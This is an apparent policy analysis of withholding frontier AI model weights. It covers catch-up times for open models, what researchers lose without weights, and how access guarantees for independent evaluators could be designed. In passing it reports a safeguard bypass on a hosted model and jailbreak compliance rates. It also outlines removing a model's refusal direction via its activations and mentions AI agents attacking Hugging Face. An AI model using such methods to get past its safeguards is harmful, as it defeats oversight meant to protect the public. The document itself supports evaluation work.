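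These figures describe how long an ability stays closed when the companies that reach it first all withhold their weights. When a company that normally publishes withholds a model, another open developer can match it much sooner. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and it scores 146.5 on the general index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also open, came out 57 days later and scores 148.2, which is close enough that the two models may be equally capable. If DeepSeek had withheld its model, the public would have waited at most two months for a slightly higher-scoring one, assuming Moonshot needed nothing from DeepSeek's release to build it.

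### What a few months of delay prevent

An invented example shows what such a delay could be worth. Suppose a model would add $20 million of harm a month if anyone could download it, and that a rival will publish a comparable model in four months. By withholding its own, the developer prevents

$20 million × 4 = $80 million

of harm. From then on, the harm continues as if the developer had never held back. If the rival needed seven months, withholding would prevent $140 million, and if the rival had already published, it would prevent nothing.

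Now suppose defenders can make the model harmless with six months of repairs. If they start at once, publishing immediately allows six months of harm ($120 million), while a four-month delay allows only two months ($40 million). Withholding still prevents $80 million of harm, but this is now two-thirds of the model's total harm. If defenders wait until attacks begin, the harm lasts six months either way, and withholding only delays the same $120 million of harm.

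Other developers could also hold back. Suppose the rival who could publish at month four agrees to wait, and so does everyone else who could publish before month ten. The table shows the harm over two years in each case.

| Situation | Harm if published now | Harm if withheld | Harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No repairs; a rival publishes at month 4 | $480m | $400m | $80m |
| Repairs start now; a rival publishes at month 4 | $120m | $40m | $80m |
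| Repairs start only after release; a rival publishes at month 4 | $120m | $120m | $0 |
| No repairs; everyone holds back until month 10 | $480m | $280m | $200m |
| Repairs start now; everyone holds back until month 10 | $120m | $0 | $120m |

An agreement to withhold a model lasts only until the first capable developer breaks it. If a rival that could release a similar model in month four refuses to join, nobody gains from the others holding back after that.

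Honest users also lose out while they wait. If they lose $15 million a month, a four-month delay with repairs under way has a net value of $20 million ($80 million less $60 million). A ten-month delay has a net loss of $30 million, because the repairs are finished after six months and the last four only cost users money. The best time to publish is month six, for a net gain of $30 million. An agreement to hold back should therefore end when the repairs are finished.

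When rivals catch up quickly, withholding a model prevents less harm, but users also wait less for it. This partly answers the objection that a delay of a few months is too short to be worthwhile. In the simplest case, with steady harm and no repairs, withholding is worthwhile whenever the monthly harm from release exceeds the monthly benefit to users, however long the delay lasts. The length matters more to the developer, which may permanently lose customers to the rival.

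### Distillation and theft

Distillation can shorten the delay because it lets a rival copy much of a hosted model's ability without the weights. The measured gaps already include its effect, since they show how long open models took to catch up by any means. Better protection against distillation might lengthen the gaps, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Someone who steals a model gets all of it at once. A government would probably keep the file to itself, so withholding would have failed against one powerful user but still worked against everyone else. A thief who posted the file online would end the delay for everyone, as happened with LLaMA. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore has to guard the file well enough to stop both kinds of thief. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the security of their weights as one reason for the slowdowns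 they announced around the start of December 2026.

### Whether the delay is worth having

Some people think delay is worthless because they expect the ability to become public whatever one company does. The prices in AISI's tests give this view some support. A long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. By the time attackers can download a model with this ability, they may also be able to use it for less than the first customers of a closed model paid.

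Chinese developers also had good reasons to keep publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists worldwide attention, investment and talent, and points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users itself while training its next model. Those reasons remain even if an American company withholds a model. But Webster also thought cyber threats to Chinese interests could eventually lead Beijing to favour more control. The limits that Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent adopted in the autumn make it less safe to assume that somebody will always publish an equivalent within months.

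People who see delay as the purpose of withholding a model accept that the ability will spread. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. This argument (second row of the table) depends on defenders starting early. They have more tools than they used to, such as Cisco's open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, reported by The Next Web.

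Four to seven months is enough for some repairs and far too short for others. A browser maker can fix a flaw within days, but attackers can work out the flaw from the published fix before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker could use a delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hospital with machines too old to update would need years.

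Defences against biological attacks take years to build, so a delay of a few months would cover only a small part of that time. The delay could still be worth having, because the possible harm in each month is much larger than from hacking. Nobody can say how long it would be, because AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, and the general indexes don't measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

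Withholding seems worthwhile for a developer that is clearly ahead of every open model in a dangerous ability, if defenders are already using the time. It achieves very little when people can already download an equally capable model. A developer with a clear lead could say which repairs it is waiting for and set a date for reconsidering, so that outsiders can tell whether anyone is using the delay. Z.ai's warnings before it published GLM-5.3 came close to this.

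## What researchers and small organisations lose without the weights

Withholding a model's weights hinders legitimate users as well as attackers. A developer can reduce the loss to legitimate users by offering more limited access, such as an API, but how well this replaces the weights depends on the task. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour through an API, and they can study its internals on someone else's servers if the owner allows it. But they can't build and publish a new model that way, or rely on the version they tested being available next month.

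### Which models researchers use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had studied a language model or used one as a research instrument. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, when the share using open-weight families reached 44.0%. Of the 2026 papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one.

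The 44.0% probably overstates how many researchers depend on having the weights. Dunivin recorded which model family each paper used but not how its authors accessed it, so someone who only sent prompts to DeepSeek's own API counts as an open-weight user. The figures also cover all of science. Bucknall and Trager's count of AI safety papers stops in April 2023, and there seems to be no newer count for safety research alone. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) comes closest, and found that papers about large general-purpose models used Meta's Llama most often.

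Llama has since lost share to Chinese models, which made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in Dunivin's single-family papers in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up half. New limits on Chinese releases would therefore affect many researchers, especially those in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

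### The least access each task needs

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) covers 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose research required access to a model's weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run on less hardware. In a comparison group of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models. The sample of 258 excludes papers that only prompted an open model, so the percentages don't show how often research on open models needs the weights.

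**Behavioural tests** require little more than API access. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited the academic references that ten open and closed models produced, a test that anyone with API accounts could repeat. Of the references that were real, between 77.3% and 91.8% were free to read, depending on the model, compared with roughly 50 to 55% of published research. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box results accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice, so the hosted product is the right thing to study when the concern is harm to its customers.

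Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. A black-box test can find a failure but can't show that none exist, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Some behavioural tests also need the probabilities a model assigns to text, which few hosted models provide. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, for example, researchers compare the probability it gives a correct sentence with the probability it gives a slightly altered, incorrect one.

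**Fine-tuning studies** can sometimes use a hosted service. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and found that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Without the weights, the researchers could not look inside GPT-4o for the cause. Most of the fine-tuning studies that Miller and colleagues read could not have been done through OpenAI's service, which accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and offered only a few settings and measures of training progress.

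Interpretability research needs access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through an API, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and so probably isn't pandering to them. A poor classifier would also fail, but this is still better evidence than a collection of harmless answers. The auditor could do all of this remotely.

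Without the weights, researchers need the provider's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off. SaferAI could not finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. But the companies' safety classifiers were off in the laboratory trial with beginners, so hosted access can work if the provider agrees. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss also involves retraining the model to be dangerous, which requires either the weights or unusually deep access to the provider's training system.

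**Exact replication** requires a version of the model that doesn't change. A provider could promise to keep one available, but a researcher with a saved copy of the weights doesn't have to rely on that promise.

| Task | Least access that suffices | What goes wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | API | Testing by hand covers too few prompts |
| Comparing the probabilities of chosen sentences | API that gives full probabilities | The model's opinion of a sentence is a poor substitute |
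| Simple fine-tuning | Fine-tuning through an API | The researcher can't change what the model has learned |
| New fine-tuning methods | Remote access to internals and training | The provider's settings rule most of them out |
| Interpretability | Remote access to internals | Explanations remain guesses |
| Tests without safeguards | Hosted model with filters off, plus retraining for the worst case | Refusals hide what the model can do |
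| Exact replication | A version the provider promises to keep | The model changes or disappears |
| Compressing, merging or adapting a model for others | Weights | The researcher has nothing to publish |

Lesser access fails completely for the work in the last row. An outsider might be allowed to build a compressed version of a model on the provider's servers, but the provider is unlikely to let them give that version away. Such work can be very useful. In 2022 university researchers modified GPT-2 to test a faster way of handling long texts, which many others have since adopted. But GPT-2 was already three years old, which suggests that researchers who develop methods need the weights of a decent model, not necessarily the best one.

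Researchers who study the behaviour of the strongest models have no such substitute. If, for instance, only frontier models tended to deceive testers, researchers could not discover this by studying an older open model. NTIA's *Recommendations* warned that prohibiting the release of weights would limit the evidence needed to judge whether the prohibition was right.

### How a hosted model changes during a study

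Providers update their hosted models when it suits their business. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases. Nobody can now recheck the GPT-3.5 result because OpenAI has retired both versions of that model. Providers could largely solve this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period and giving some assurance that it had not changed. According to the paper, no provider was known to do all this.

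A provider can also change the system around the model. Most chat services add hidden instructions to each prompt, and many filter the answers or search the web. An outsider who sees a change in behaviour can't tell which part caused it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the American government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the model returned on 1 July. A researcher who had begun a study on launch day would have lost access within days, with no date for the model's return.

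Fable 5 came back under the same name but worked differently. Anthropic had not changed the core model, but it had added a classifier that blocked certain cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the company admitted this would also catch some harmless coding requests. The benchmarking group BridgeMind reran its tests and said the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. No one has independently verified that figure, and it may mostly reflect answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when it redirected a request, so a careful researcher could have excluded those answers. Without such notices, they might have concluded that Fable 5 had become worse at programming.

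Cost can also end a study. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it through 7 July, and after that they had to pay with separate credits. A study that needs 50,000 answers can easily become unaffordable halfway through. Researchers using downloaded weights still have to pay for computing, but they can shop around for it.

### Terms of use and closed accounts

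Providers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to attempt. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wrote that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for running such tests or publishing the results. The fear had some basis, since Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether the generator reproduced images from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues considered the companies' own researcher programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

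*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that the reporting of flaws in AI systems lagged far behind that in software security. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, but whoever found it had no established way to warn all the affected companies.

This is good evidence that the rules discourage legitimate work, but it doesn't show how much. The 2024 paper rests largely on its authors' experience of research on AI systems. Studies that people decided not to attempt don't appear in the literature, so they would be hard to count properly.

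Progress since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, concluding that the law in question was not the main cause of the obstacles researchers described. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting ways around its safeguards. This is a real improvement for people who look for jailbreaks, but it does less for someone studying whether a chatbot flatters its users or gives worse advice in Swahili. Anthropic's API credits for researchers helped with the cost of testing, but its standard usage policies still applied, so the credits didn't widen the range of tests researchers were allowed to run.

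The Fable 5 episode may also discourage researchers from reporting weaknesses. After Amazon's researchers reported one, every user in the world lost access to the model. Others who find a bypass may now wonder whether reporting it will end their own projects and their colleagues'. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, which might make future reactions more proportionate.

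Researchers who hold the weights face much less of this risk, because the developer has no account to close. A licence can still forbid certain uses, and a court can enforce it.

### The hardware needed to run a large model

A researcher who has the weights still needs somewhere to run them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

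A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 GB each, has

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

of memory. That leaves 128 GB for everything the model has to keep track of while it works, and long prompts from several users could quickly fill it. Renting the server at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $576 a day, or about $24,000 for a six-week study.

Leading open models are about this size. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fit on the server with memory left over, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would need two servers. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computation but almost no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

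Retraining takes far more memory. Conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter because the computer also has to store how it is adjusting each one. For the trillion-parameter model, that comes to 16,000 GB, or 15 servers. Most academic groups therefore use methods that need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

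People can also compress a model to half a byte per parameter, which would bring the trillion-parameter model down to 500 GB. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that use of such compression has grown fivefold. But a compressed model can behave a little differently from the original, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

Most people use smaller models. theCUBE Research finds that, among models that state their size, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads. Researchers also tend to use smaller models. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Moonshot's very large Kimi models appear in just 19 of the 16,125 single-family papers that Dunivin found for 2026. If a developer withholds a trillion-parameter model, few university groups lose a model they could have run themselves.

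Researchers and small organisations that can't run a very large model themselves still lose something when its weights are withheld, because other companies could have run it for them. Moonshot had so few chips in July 2025 that its own Kimi K2 service was painfully slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. People could still use the same model through outside hosts. When a very large model is published, small users often benefit from the choice of hosts rather than from being able to download it.

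### Studying a model's internals remotely

Some hosts let researchers do much more than send prompts and read replies. The best known is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American academic service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared servers. A researcher uses a tool called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. NDIF runs the program on its copy of the model and sends back the results.

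A group that wants to know what makes a model refuse requests could record the model's activations for 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. It could then remove that difference from the activations while the model answers a new harmful prompt. If the model stops refusing, the group has probably found part of the mechanism. The group can do this with a laptop instead of a server with a terabyte of memory, and without ever holding the weights.

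NDIF shows that remote white-box research is practical, at least when the model's owner cooperates. But NDIF and its European counterpart rely on open-weight models. If developers stopped publishing their best ones, these services would have only ageing models to offer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* found no closed model that gave outsiders access to its internal states. A developer could install similar software in its own data centre, so the main obstacles are consent, money and security.

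Security is a fair concern, since deep access can help someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model that they can inspect freely, then submit them to run on the real one. This would suit an audit with a fixed plan much better than exploratory research, since an interpretability researcher may try dozens of small experiments in an afternoon, each based on the results of the last.

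Auditors could also visit in person. AI developers could host them in a secure room, much as nuclear sites host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300. The auditors would have full access with little risk of a leak, but few doctoral students could afford the trip.

### Small firms, hospitals and governments

Most organisations that build on AI models care less about access to a model's internals than about keeping their data on their own machines and having a model that will still work next year.

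Hospitals have the clearest need for local control. Miller and colleagues describe SkinGPT-4, which combines an open language model with a vision model to help diagnose skin diseases from photographs. They note that open models are a strong alternative in medicine, where privacy concerns can stop hospitals from sending data to an outside company. A provider can offer strict contracts or servers in the hospital's own country, but the hospital and its patients still have to trust the provider.

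A hospital doesn't usually need the most capable model. If an open model from last year can summarise patient records accurately, the hospital loses little when developers withhold this year's best one. The loss grows if developers keep withholding new models, because the hospital's model falls further behind each year.

Financial firms increasingly want to run models in-house for tasks such as pricing options, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Some hesitate to build on Chinese models because the resulting systems might inherit political censorship and, for instance, play down risks in China's property market. CTGT, an American company, tested this by training a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence for them, while the new model described the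 evidence. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it sells customised models to such firms, and it tested only one pair of models. Still, the result suggests that a regulated firm could adapt a Chinese model if Western developers published nothing comparable.

For start-ups, suddenly losing access to a model is the greater danger. Haitham Mengad, whose company Stems Labs makes AI music tools, told Dawn that he first realised how dependent he was on Fable 5 when it disappeared. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. Much of that fall probably came before the suspension on 12 June, so rising prices are a likelier cause than fear of being cut off. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, while a firm that has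 spent months adjusting its product to one model can't move so quickly.

Governments need a stable supply of models over longer periods. Singapore's national AI programme relies on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder. It can keep the versions it has, but if Alibaba kept its next model closed, Singapore would have to either fall behind or buy access like any other customer.

The monetary value of all this is unclear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on related cases, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies. That comparison favours open models, because most open-source software runs on an old laptop, while advanced models need more powerful hardware.

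## How a minimum-access guarantee could be designed

Even with a minimum-access guarantee, a university group might get a version of the model that is useless for its study, or finish the study and find that the company can block publication. The guarantee therefore has to specify who qualifies, which models it covers, how much access researchers get and for how long, whose computers they use, who pays, what they may publish, and who hears appeals. Most of these choices involve trade-offs between usefulness, security and independence from the developer.

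### The schemes so far

The closest existing equivalent to a minimum-access guarantee is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 3.5 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, written by independent experts appointed by the European Commission, commits signatories to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to their models. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

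Anthropic and OpenAI have promised deeper access to far fewer people. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. In October Anthropic opened its internal systems to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

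The Manhattan Institute's trade of open-weight releases for antitrust protection, which it proposed in October, would be a different kind of guarantee.

| Choice | EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Embedded evaluators | Manhattan Institute proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Evaluators who meet the provider's published criteria | Organisations the company picks | Everyone |
| Which models | The strongest on the market, unless exempt | Includes unreleased models and training runs | Models that pass independent tests |
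| Level of access | At least the model's outputs and visible reasoning | Close to an employee's at Anthropic; set by the task at OpenAI | Weights |
| How long | No fixed period | Four months for one team at OpenAI | Permanent |
| Whose computers | The provider chooses | Mainly the company's | The user's, or any host's |
| Who pays | The provider | Varies | The user pays for computing |
| Publication | Usually within 30 business days | Subject to redactions, and sometimes approval | No permission needed |
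| Appeals | No route for applicants | Evaluators can object to redactions in public | No application to refuse |

Ordinary academics have had much more limited options, such as Anthropic's API credits (typically $1,000 in 2025) and OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Neither entitled researchers to access a withheld model.

### Who qualifies

A developer can give access to a few organisations it picks, to applicants who meet published criteria, or to anyone who accepts its rules. Picking a few organisations best protects the company's secrets but makes the research least independent, because the company chooses its own critics.

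Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and must not hold its shares or depend on it financially. But it named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture's specialists may do good work, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

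Under the EU Code, providers must publish their criteria for judging applications, and can set stricter ones for versions of a model with fewer safeguards. This resembles Bucknall and Trager's plan to give many people shallow access and a few deep access. However, the provider writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are "adequate", so a company that had admitted three friendly teams could turn down a fourth.

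The Code's requirements for teams that test models before release could serve as a common standard. Team members can qualify with a doctorate, published research or equivalent experience, with three years of relevant work, or by having built a recognised test. An independent tester with no university post could meet these conditions.

Security requirements are harder for small groups to meet. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A university laboratory whose students share an office and present unfinished work every week would struggle to do this. If every applicant had to meet METR's standard, the guarantee would mainly serve METR and organisations like it. Most academic studies don't need access to secrets of this kind, so it would be better to match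 the security duties to the information each project can access.

The Code's access measure and the embedded programmes are for evaluators, so neither would help a start-up that builds on a model. A minimum-access guarantee for small firms would need different terms, such as a year's notice before a provider retires a version.

### Which models to cover

The simplest rule would cover any model a company sells while withholding its weights. The EU Code is narrower and concerns four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A group studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili would probably have no claim to access under it.

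The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the provider has already assessed. To use this exemption, the provider must know the earlier model well. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

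Exempting models that don't clearly beat the company's earlier ones saves evaluators from testing every minor update. The exemption suits research on dangerous abilities better than research on unexpected behaviour, since a model can score the same as its predecessor and still behave differently in untested ways. A flagship that clearly beats the earlier models wouldn't normally be exempt, so the guarantee would still cover the model a company is most likely to withhold.

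A guarantee that covers only released models would leave a further gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't learn from an API. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more embedded evaluation, but the attack is a good example of the problem.

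Giving hundreds of academics access to unreleased models would be a much greater security risk than letting them study models already on sale. The guarantee should probably give many researchers a minimum level of access to models on sale, and provide a small, closely supervised programme for models still in development.

### How much access, for how long and on whose computers

A provider that signs the Code must give evaluators the most capable version of each covered model on the market, and the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk under study. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering (its chain of thought), the provider must share that too. Such access would have let SaferAI finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7.

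The provider can offer all this through an API, at its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. Most providers will presumably choose the API. Measure 3.5 does not mention fine-tuning or access to a model's internals, but the Code's rules for testing before release cover both. Under those rules, evaluation teams can get activations and gradients where appropriate, and must test safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning when the safety judgment depends on those safeguards. An outsider the company appoints before release could therefore get much deeper access than one who applies afterwards.

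Embedded evaluators have even more access. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. OpenAI instead gives each organisation the access its assessment requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run.

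Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but says the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He seems right, based on the published terms. Even a thorough evaluator who is confined to one training run can miss a problem in the next. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so it may widen them later.

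Studies differ even more in the time they need than in the access they need. The Code's guideline is 20 business days for tests before release, and the Code sets no period for access afterwards. METR spent about 11 weeks on a separate study of Anthropic's internal data, and Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. A longer stay lets researchers follow up on unexpected results, but it also gives them more time to leak something and more reason to stay on good terms with their hosts. A minimum-access guarantee could set a default of six months, which would suit academic timetables, and let either side ask for a different period.

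Running the work on the developer's computers protects the weights, but the developer could watch what researchers try. The Code partly addresses this by letting providers look at evaluators' results only to assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and by barring them from training on the tests without permission.

A public research centre could also host the model, which would give researchers more independence. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) warns that academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing, which influences the questions they ask. Public hosting would reduce that influence, but the developer would have to trust a second organisation with a file it considers too dangerous to publish. For the most dangerous models, the extra copy may not be worth the risk, and a reasonable compromise would be for an independent body to administer access on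 the developer's own servers.

### Who pays

Measure 3.5 gives evaluators free access to the model but does not necessarily cover their salaries, which usually cost a university group more than the queries. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

Refusing a company's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and tokens that it also uses for its own research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that because it needed to stay on good terms with AI companies, it offered participants a "silent exit option", was fairly reluctant to contest redactions and in some cases left out an unflattering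 claim. A doctoral student who needs the same company's permission next year will feel this pressure more than a well-known organisation with its own funding.

A levy on large developers could pay for access without letting any of them choose whom to fund. For example, a 0.1% levy on one company's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for 200 projects at $100,000 each. The government could pay instead, but researchers would then depend on its annual budget. The companies' open letter of July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asks policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. That would help them run models they can download, but it wouldn't give them access to closed models.

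### Freedom to publish

A safe harbour protects researchers who keep to stated rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical one is a promise not to close or restrict their accounts. The Code's access measure includes both. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results, as long as the evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
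- do not unlawfully access or misuse confidential user data;
- do not deliberately endanger public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the provider's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the provider delay publication beyond 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger. That limit, about six weeks, seems reasonable for fixing a hosted model. The exception is harder to judge, because a company could claim that almost any good attack on its safeguards is too dangerous to describe.

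The protection also covers only the evaluators the provider admits. Reid Southen was an ordinary Midjourney user when the company suspended him, so such a promise might not have helped him. A broader guarantee could protect anyone who follows the same rules, whether or not a provider has admitted them. Governments could limit the guarantee to non-commercial research, but that would exclude many professional testers. A company can waive only its own legal claims, so protection from prosecutors or other companies would need a law.

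Embedded evaluators see more but have less freedom to publish what they see. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under Anthropic's later terms, evaluators with the narrowest access, including SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish. METR does not need approval, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings, but the company can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

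METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of Anthropic's internal data that began before the September pledge, illustrates how redaction rights can work in practice. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but, by METR's account, removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could list important evidence it was unable to discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

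Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but the same redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much redaction they would have accepted for safety alone.

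Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows confidential evidence to be redacted, but findings can't be redacted merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. The confirmation requirement protects staff who speak carelessly and discourages rumours, but an employee's warning may never appear in the report if no document supports it.

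### Who hears appeals

None of these access schemes provides for a neutral body that could overrule a developer. Small companies that sign the Code can ask the EU's AI Office for help with the access measure, but the measure doesn't give researchers a way to appeal a rejected application. METR has the right to object publicly, which may embarrass Anthropic into giving way, but objecting doesn't itself give anyone access to the missing evidence.

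An appeals panel would hear from applicants who think a company wrongly rejected them and evaluators who think it censored them. Three people could probably handle both kinds of dispute if they understood AI research and security and had no financial tie to the company. For a disputed redaction, they would read the full text in confidence and decide whether publishing it would endanger the public, harm the business or merely embarrass it. They could then publish a short judgment even if the evidence stayed secret.

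The drawback is that more people would learn the secrets. Panels can also be slow, and a ruling that takes a year may concern a model the company has already retired. A limit of 20 business days would reduce delays, and an independent body could appoint the panel so that companies don't choose their own judges.

### Publishing another model instead

A developer could keep its best model closed and publicly release the weights of a weaker or smaller one. Users would choose where to run it, what to study and when to publish, and nobody would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

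In the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer want a predictable schedule for American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The authors also cite 2025 tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

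The laboratories have good reason to want the protection Congress could offer in trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a joint promise to slow down could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection. A company that didn't plan to cooperate with its rivals would have less reason to accept the trade.

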